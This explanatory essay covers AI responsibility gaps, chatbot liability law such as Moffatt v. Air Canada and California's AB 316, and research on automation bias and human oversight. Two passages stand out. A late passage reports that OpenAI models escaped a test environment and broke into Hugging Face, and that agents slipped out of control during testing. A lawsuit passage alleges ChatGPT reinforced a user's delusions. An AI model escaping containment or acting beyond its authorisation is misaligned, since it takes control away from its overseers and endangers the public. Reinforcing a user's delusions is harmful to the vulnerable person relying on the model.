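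Two other philosophers doubt that the gap is as serious as it seems. Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that holding someone responsible is a flexible set of practices, not a single act of blame. These include demanding reasons, criticising someone's character and imposing a penalty, and he thought they could stretch to cover new technology. The nurse could ask the bank for its reasons even if nobody there deserved a penalty. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), challenged believers in the gap to say when it occurs and why it would be bad.

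The challenge is useful because some of the harms that people fear from a responsibility gap don't depend on the gap. The bank can compensate the nurse without being at fault, so she need not go without help, and the law can give the bank a reason not to become careless. Neither measure gives the nurse a person she can justifiably resent, but even if she wants one, it doesn't follow that such a person must exist.

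### Four gaps instead of one

Part of the dispute comes from treating every kind of responsibility as the same. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) divided the gap into four, which raise different questions about the bank:

| Gap | What is missing | The question in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Did someone ignore a risk that he should have dealt with? |
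| Moral accountability | People who can understand and explain what they did to others | Can the staff give the nurse a reason for the refusal? |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain decisions to the public | Can a regulator find out how the program treats applicants? |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and willing to prevent harm | Is it anyone's job to look for rules like the one about the factory? |

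Matthias was mainly concerned with culpability, which is the hardest of the four to fix because reorganising a bank cannot make a careful person blameworthy. The other three depend much more on how the bank is organised. It could buy a program whose decisions staff can explain, keep records for the regulator and give a named employee time to look for misleading patterns. If it fails to do this, someone at the bank may be culpable too, because they should have known better.

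The benefits officer's department could have all four problems at once or only one. The officer may be blameless because her screen hid the wage records, but still work in an office where nobody can explain a fraud score. The claimant would then still have reason to complain that nobody will tell him why his payment stopped.

### Choices that people might be glad to hand over

John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A tragic choice, in his sense, is one in which moral considerations conflict and no option satisfies them all. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it equally will fail one of them whatever she does. Danaher described three ways of coping. People can tell themselves that the choice was not really tragic, give it to someone else, or make it themselves and live with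 the consequences. Each has drawbacks, and handing the choice to another person only moves the burden. If a machine made the choice, nobody would have to bear that burden, provided that people accepted the resulting gap.

This is a serious argument for the doctor, who may suffer for years over a decision that nobody could have made well. It does not help the bank, because the nurse was a good borrower and the bank faced no conflict. It simply made a mistake. Setting the threshold is the closest lending comes to a tragic choice, because a stricter threshold turns away more good borrowers and a looser one leaves more people in debt they can't repay. People usually make that choice when they set up the program, and they can be asked to defend it.

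The same is true of the ventilator. Someone has to decide whether the machine should favour the younger patient, the sicker one or neither, so some of the burden moves to the people who write the rule. A lottery would avoid this, but it wouldn't need an intelligent machine. Officials could also use Danaher's argument to avoid responsibility for ordinary decisions, such as whether to check a wage record, by describing them as painful dilemmas best left to software.

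### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Courts have so far shown little sympathy for the idea that a machine is responsible for its own actions. In the best-known case, from Canada, Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022 after the death of a grandmother. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested that passengers could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare after booking. Employees later told Moffatt that the airline did not allow this. According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability*, Moffatt claimed the $880 price difference.

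Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, rejected this argument on 14 February 2024. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". That description is Rivers's summary of the airline's position, though many reports have attributed it to Air Canada. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

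The rest of the decision used ordinary law. Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* explains that, for negligent misrepresentation, the tribunal had to find that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt relied on the information and lost money. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot had provided a link to the correct policy, but this defence also failed, and Rivers ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

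Sookman (2024) considered *Moffatt v. Air Canada* important because it reaffirmed a well-established principle, but that is also a reason not to overstate its significance. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and it apparently heard no evidence about how the chatbot worked or who had designed it. It also did not need to consider a machine whose behaviour nobody could have foreseen, because a company that lets a chatbot answer questions about fares can easily foresee that it will sometimes get a fare wrong.

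### California's AB 316

California has put a similar principle into law. Assembly Bill 316, signed in October 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that is alleged to have harmed the plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

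The section defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that varies in its autonomy and can infer from its input how to produce outputs that influence its surroundings. This definition would cover the system at the nurse's bank. It might not cover a fixed calculation such as Robodebt's income averaging, but such a calculation would also be hard to describe as autonomous.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for state senators, acknowledged that there were no examples of defendants who had successfully used the argument the bill targeted, and cited Air Canada as one that had tried. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, treated this as a point in the bill's favor. Its letter to the governor, *Request for Signature* (2025), described the bill as a clarification of existing law that would spare injured people years of litigation.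 The letter pointed out that AI has no bank account and no insurance, so a plaintiff who could recover only from the machine would recover nothing.

The institute compared AI developers to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who can't shift the blame to the dog. The comparison makes AB 316 sound stronger than it is, because in California a dog's owner is generally liable for a bite even if he was careful, a rule known as strict liability. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains that AB 316 does not impose strict liability. It removes one defence, and the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case.

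The section also creates no new right to sue. Nobody is entitled to a loan, so the nurse would first need a legal claim, such as discrimination, and having worked in a factory may not be a protected characteristic. The section does not apply to criminal trials either, so it would not have affected the prosecution of the Uber safety driver in Arizona even if the crash had happened in California.

Few people have yet tried to use AB 316. In July 2026 Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI over a suicide attempt in March 2025. He alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his religious delusions instead of directing him to help. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) invokes AB 316 to prevent OpenAI from arguing that the model autonomously caused his injuries. No court appears to have ruled on the law yet. OpenAI may also dispute whether it applies, because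 the events took place nine months before it came into force. The date should matter less if a court accepts that AB 316 only clarified existing law.

### What the rule leaves open

Business groups had worried that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Legislators responded by adding a clause that preserves other defences. A defendant can still contest causation, foreseeability and each party's share of the fault. If the nurse did have a claim, the bank could use all three:

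- **Causation.** The bank could show that it would have refused her anyway, perhaps because she had asked for more than its rules allow.
- **Foreseeability.** It could argue that no reasonable bank would have expected the program to learn such a rule.
- **Shared fault.** It could blame the vendor for a design flaw, or the nurse if she had entered the wrong employment dates.

Much of Matthias's argument can still be used in a defence based on foreseeability. The bank is not allowed to argue that the program acted autonomously, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the program would do, and the usual reason would be that the program had learned it without anyone's instruction. The first defence treats the machine as the author of the harm, while the second concerns what the bank knew or should have known. But both may rest on the same evidence, and judges will have to decide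 where the permitted defence becomes the forbidden one.

Negligence law generally requires that a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not the exact way it came about. The bank would therefore probably struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because wrongful refusals are the most obvious way a lending program can fail. A defendant would have a stronger case if its system caused a kind of harm that nobody had connected with such systems before.

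In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the incident as evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. Both statements could be true, because a company can foresee that its models might do something dangerous without directing them to do it.

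According to the state's complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). If any of those incidents happened before July, it would be harder to call the attack a surprise. The suit is for unfair competition and public nuisance, so the court may never have to apply AB 316. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

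Causation can be just as difficult. A plaintiff who alleges a design defect normally has to identify it. The National Law Review notes that developers may reply that no specific piece of programming produced a given output, and that often nobody knows precisely why the system produced it. The plaintiff would then face the same obstacle as a subpostmaster who had to find a bug in Horizon from his branch terminal, even though the defendant would not be blaming the machine.

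Participants in Nyilasy and colleagues' studies could assign some of the responsibility to the AI, but a jury dividing fault cannot. An AI system is not a legal person, so its share is zero however independent it seemed. Suppose a jury finds that the nurse lost $50,000 and that the vendor was 60 percent at fault, the bank 30 percent and the nurse 10 percent. The vendor should end up paying $30,000 and the bank $15,000, while the nurse bears the remaining $5,000.

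This does not guarantee that the right people will pay. The section covers everyone from the company that built a model to the business that uses it, and a small lender may know almost nothing about how its rented program works. Mondaq advises such businesses to check who bears the cost under their contracts. A large vendor can often dictate those terms, so the business may pay for a fault that only the vendor could have found.

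### Paying and being to blame

Legal liability determines who must put a harm right, which is often what the injured person needs most. It is a poor guide to blame, because either can exist without the other. A legislature could make banks pay for every wrongful refusal, however careful they had been, much as employers already pay for their employees' negligence. The nurse would be compensated, but the payment would not make anyone guilty.

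People can be to blame without being liable. A lending manager who suspected the program had learned a bad rule and chose not to check has behaved badly, even if the nurse has no legal claim. The anti-corruption commission's findings against two Robodebt officials, for example, did not lead to prosecutions. Many lawsuits also end before a court decides whether anyone was at fault. In May 2025, a judge allowed claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed, but the parties later settled, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

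AB 316 and the Air Canada decision do reject one version of the excuse, that responsibility passes from the company to the machine. Most philosophers on both sides of the debate would reject it too, since even those who believe in the gap think the responsibility is lost, not that the machine acquires it. But barring a defendant from using an argument does not show that he had control or knowledge. If the careful bank could not have prevented the refusal, the California law does not make it any more to blame.

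In a case like the benefits officer's, a court ruling against her employer would settle almost nothing about her own moral responsibility. The court could order the department to compensate the claimant without asking whether the officer lacked the ten minutes needed to open the wage record or had them and didn't bother.

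## Does making someone answerable restore judgment?

California's law stops a company from blaming its machine after someone has been harmed. An employer could try to prevent the harm by telling the officer in advance that she will have to answer for what she does with each flag. Whether this would work depends on which of the competing accounts is right. If she follows the software to avoid blame, she should follow it less when it no longer protects her, and more when she could be blamed for ignoring it. If her attention lapses, having to answer should help only when it makes her look at the right records. If she feels like the system's instrument, any reminder that the decision is hers should help, whichever part of her work she has to answer for.

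### Answerable for what?

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using the flight simulation from their 1999 experiment. They told one group of students that they would have to justify their overall performance, another the accuracy of their responses, a third their speed, and a fourth how well they tracked the moving target. A fifth group did not have to justify anything.

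Students who had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer automation errors, but those who had to answer for speed or tracking did not benefit in the same way. This fits the attention account well, because a student who expects questions about the moving target has no extra reason to look at the gauges. It fits the agentic shift less well, since all four groups knew they would have to answer for something. The cover view can also explain the result, because only the first two groups could expect blame for following a wrong instruction.

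Experienced staff may respond differently. When Mosier and colleagues told airline pilots that they would be accountable, the pilots' performance did not change significantly, but those who felt more accountable checked more carefully. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported the same link among students. But conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, so the link does not show that telling staff they are accountable makes them check more carefully.

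Telling people that they are responsible may do even less. *Check the box!* describes an experiment in which people chose between job applicants using a dashboard with a calculated suitability score. According to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, 93 people took part. Participants told that the system could make errors checked its output more thoroughly, but those told only that they were responsible for the decision did not. A notice on the officer's screen that reads "You are responsible for this decision" does not make her accountable if nobody asks her to explain her decisions.

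Two smaller experiments had more encouraging results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) had 40 people share resources with an automated partner in a computer game. He told half to expect an interview afterwards and told the other half that he was not collecting data.

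Wilkins found significant differences in three of eleven measures: the number of resources people shared and both players' scores. These are closely related, because sharing a resource affects both scores. The groups did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, which was his measure of accountability itself. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which appears to report the same experiment, adds that the accountable group took more time. That group was evidently more engaged, but sharing more with an automated partner does not show that people were better at catching its mistakes.

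Wilkins designed his study to address a problem with the earlier ones, in which a researcher was present as an authority figure. He cites Milgram to show why this matters. Students who check the gauges because a professor will question them may be obeying the professor, and could stop when she leaves. If so, an officer who becomes more careful during an audit may not have started to see the decisions as her own. Wilkins also notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last.

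### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Laboratory experiments cannot reproduce the blame a judge faces when someone he released commits a crime. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used Kentucky court records to study how judges respond to advice when such blame is possible. Her data cover about 131,000 cases between March 2011 and June 2013. In each, a court officer telephoned a judge, described the case and the defendant, and could report a simple points system's rating (low, moderate or high) of the risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. Within a few minutes, the judge decided whether to require money bail, a sum the defendant had to post to leave jail.

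In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how officers calculated the points. A judge who disagreed only had to say a few words, such as "flight risk".

This sequence lets Albright separate information from cover. If an algorithm influences judges only by predicting what defendants will do, the recommendation should have made no difference, because judges could already hear the risk level. If it also protects them from blame, they should have released more of the defendants it covered. Her model assumes that a judge requires money bail when

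*P*(misconduct) × *cost of misconduct* > *P*(detention) × *cost of detention*.

A judge deciding whether to require money bail compares two products. The first is the chance that a defendant released without it will miss court or be rearrested, multiplied by the harm that would do to the judge's reputation. The second is the chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail, multiplied by the harm to the judge from detaining him. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of misconduct is 20 percent and its harm to the judge is 10, while the chance of detention is 50 percent and its harm to the judge is 3. The first product is 2 and the second is 1.5, so the judge requires money bail. If he can now say that he followed the state's recommendation, the harm from misconduct might fall from 10 to 6. The first product falls to 1.2, so he releases the same defendant without money bail,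 although his estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a baseline of 31 percent. There was no similar increase for high-risk defendants. But the law also required judges to consider the risk levels. Some judges may have ignored them before, so part of the increase may have been due to the information itself.

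To estimate how large that part was, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the boundaries between risk levels. Scoring low rather than moderate changed only the label the judge heard. After June 2011, scoring moderate rather than high also brought a recommendation to release.

| Boundary | Jump in release without money bail before the law | Jump after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
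| Moderate to low | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| High to moderate | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

At the boundary where only the label changed, the jump before the law was about 80 percent as large as the jump afterwards. From this, Albright infers that judges had already used the risk levels in about 80 percent of cases. Allowing for the remaining 20 percent, she estimates that the recommendation itself raised the share of defendants who avoided money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points at the other boundary. This is a rise of about 30 to 40 percent, because 16 percent of defendants just above that boundary avoided money bail.

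She also looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges had little need for a points system to see that these defendants were low-risk, but the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

Albright shows convincingly that the recommendation did more than inform judges, but it is less certain that it influenced them by protecting them from blame. The recommendation came from the state legislature, and a judge might have followed it because he thought courts should respect the legislature's wishes. Milgram could count this as deference to a legitimate authority, but neither of Albright's two theories accounts for it. Her direct evidence about blame is anecdotal, such as a report she quotes that New York judges often said they had released people only "because the law forced them to". The abstract on the website of the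 Minneapolis Fed, where Albright works, does not mention liability and refers only to a change in the cost of certain decisions.

The effect also does not seem to depend on a computer. Albright describes a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl that used mistakes people had made in calculating the sentences recommended by guidelines. Recommendations that were accidentally too high or too low still affected the sentences imposed. This supports the reply that an institution's printed rule can have the authority that Postman attributed to computers.

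### Answerable to whom?

If judges follow an algorithm partly to protect themselves from blame, those who most fear public anger should follow it most closely. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that bail judges up for re-election in competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

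These judges were highly answerable, and being so made them defer more. They may have wanted protection in case a released defendant committed a crime, or thought that detaining people would please voters, whether or not an algorithm was involved. Neither motive has much to do with judging individual cases better. Albright cites a finding that judges become harsher after an unrelated local defendant is arrested for a violent crime.

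The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock explained in a 1999 review why accountability can have such different effects. As Wilkins recounts, it helps most when people know before they decide that they will be held accountable, but don't know their audience's views. People who know what the audience wants can provide it. Lerner and Tetlock also found it better to ask people how they reached a decision than to judge them by the outcome. A judge nearing an election is in almost the opposite situation, because voters will notice one terrible outcome and are unlikely to ask how he weighed the evidence.

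The officer's manager could create the same problem by asking only about fraud she missed. He would do better to pick some of her files at random, including cases that turned out well, and ask what she looked at before deciding. She could not prepare for this by guessing whether he wanted more payments stopped or fewer.

### Deciding before the advice appears

An employer can also change the screen so that the officer has to think before she can defer, most simply by hiding the score until she has recorded her own judgment. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people in Spain used an AI system that was sometimes wrong to help them judge whether defendants were guilty. The first experiment had 150 participants, none chosen for legal experience. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy, particularly if they saw it before making their own judgment.

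Deciding first also has drawbacks. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with AI assistance. Those who had to decide first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording a judgment gives people something to defend. If the system is good, they may make more errors by rejecting correct advice than they avoid by resisting wrong advice.

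People also dislike designs that make them think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several with 199 participants, including one that asked people to decide before seeing the advice and one that made them wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants rated the most effective ones least favourably. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than people who do not, so they may not help much where over-reliance is most likely.

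The officer would need 400 minutes a day to reach her own view on all forty claims before seeing their scores. Doing this only for flagged claims would take much less time, since the software flags about 6 percent of claims in the invented fraud figures, or two or three of her forty. But being asked to decide first would then tell her that a claim is flagged. The department could solve this by mixing in an equal number of unflagged claims, which would bring the total to around 47 minutes a day. Those extra claims would also give it a chance to find fraud that the software had missed.

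Other designs leave the advice visible but encourage people to question it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested counter-explanations, which give reasons why the AI might be wrong. When they appeared only at moments when users trusted the AI highly, over-reliance fell by 10 to 23 percent and the accuracy of final decisions rose by 8 to 20 percent. They worked less well when they were always on the screen. In one task, constant counter-explanations left high-trust users worse off than none, perhaps because people stop reading a warning that is always there. A real system would have to detect when an officer trusts it too much, which is harder than writing the counter-explanations.

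*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several kinds of display. When users could see how confident the AI was, they became better at following it when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. Reflective questions prompted people to examine its reasoning. Visual explanations brought a small, statistically insignificant improvement, and users who saw the AI's past performance still tended to follow it when it was wrong. Simply showing people more information is therefore a poor remedy. A confidence figure also helps only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong, and a system that double-counts wages might report high confidence that the claimant is cheating.

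### A human in the loop by law

European law relies heavily on human oversight. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

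Under guidance that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation can't avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions just by having an employee click on every result. The review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But a claimant would find it hard to prove that an employee had clicked without reviewing the result.

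In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union made such arrangements harder to defend. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but refused to reveal how it weighted the information. It argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

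The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, it reasoned, people would often have no way to get the score explained, because the lender that makes the formal decision usually cannot explain it and the agency that can would have no duty to do so.

Like SCHUFA, the benefits office's vendor argues that its score is only advice. Under this ruling, whether that is true depends on how staff use the score, not on what the contract calls it. If officers stop nearly every payment that the software flags, a court could treat the flag as the decision. The ruling leaves open how much reliance counts as "drawing strongly" on a score. A department worried about relying too much might tell its officers to ignore a few flags each week, which would lower the the share of flags they follow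 without requiring them to judge any claims.

The EU's AI Act instead tries to make the person in the loop more capable. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

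Naming automation bias in a law is progress, but awareness is a weak remedy. Learning about both kinds of error only partly helped Skitka's students. Neither article sets a minimum time for each case or limits how many cases one person may oversee. The articles also do not yet apply to high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as deciding who receives benefits, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

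### Green's objection and the best reply

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies and concluded that the whole approach is flawed. He argues that people cannot do what these policies ask of them because they cannot reliably tell good output from bad. The policies therefore fail to help, and they also do harm because an agency can answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it. Both vendors and agencies can then avoid accountability for the damage.

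The welfare department could use its officer in this way. Because she is there, it can say that a human reviews every flag, instead of having to defend software whose flags are wrong 85 percent of the time.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. It could adopt the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved this justification through a democratic process. The department would have to show beforehand that its officers can catch the algorithm's errors, whereas now the claimant has to show that the officer failed him.

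A defender of human oversight can reply that people often fail at it because of the conditions they work in. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, who had other information about each family, did better. A person can also consider facts that a program has no field for, which matters to the claimant even if the officer does not reduce the overall error rate.

The reply is strongest on what happens when institutions fail. Australia's Cabinet considered the Robodebt proposal, but officials had given it a misleading version. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw the problem in the cases she handled. Institutional review depends on honest information from the agency, and the staff who work on individual cases are among the few who can contradict a misleading account.

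This reply is a good reason to keep human reviewers, but it does not show that Green is wrong to demand evidence. He would allow human oversight where an agency can show that it works. Taylor's experience partly supports him, because she noticed the fault but could do nothing about it. A department could meet his demand fairly easily by secretly adding claims with known errors to the officer's queue and counting how many she catches. If she catches almost none, the department should stop describing her as a safeguard.

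### When a named person really decides

Whether the officer decides, or only lends her name to the decision, depends on four conditions that her department controls.

She needs time to check each claim. At ten minutes a claim, forty claims would leave her 50 minutes of a seven-and-a-half-hour day for everything else, and sixty would be impossible. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green says the people who review decisions to ban Gmail accounts "are on a tight schedule". A department may not notice the damage at first, because the office would look most efficient while its officers were losing the habit of checking. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* describes research in which systems that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance, after which people missed even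 obvious errors.

She also needs information that does not come from the system she is checking. If the software used the same duplicated wages to produce both the score and the summary of the claimant's income on her screen, they will agree even though both are wrong. She needs the original wage records, a way to reach the employer or the claimant, and some idea of which kinds of claim the software gets wrong.

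She has authority to refuse only if her refusal changes what happens. If she rejects a flag and the payment stops anyway while a supervisor considers her reasons, the software's output has still determined whether the claimant can pay this month's rent. A choice that changes nothing would make her a convenient person to blame and, as the drone experiment suggested, may leave her feeling responsible for a result she could not prevent.

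The last condition, that refusing carries no penalty, is the easiest to break by accident, because even having to fill in a form can be a penalty. In the annotation experiment *Bias in the Loop*, having to type the right value was enough to discourage people from correcting an AI. If the officer has to write a paragraph when she ignores a flag, she should have to write one when she follows it. A manager who reviews the flags she ignored should review the same share of those she followed, and ask the same questions about both.

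In the earlier example of unequal blame, she was better off stopping a payment unless she was more than 80 percent sure that the claimant was honest. Equal blame would lower that threshold to 50 percent. If the department treated a wrongly stopped payment as twice as serious as a wrongly approved one, she would stop a payment only when she was more than two-thirds sure of fraud. A flag that is right 15 percent of the time could not make her that sure, so she would have to open the wage record.
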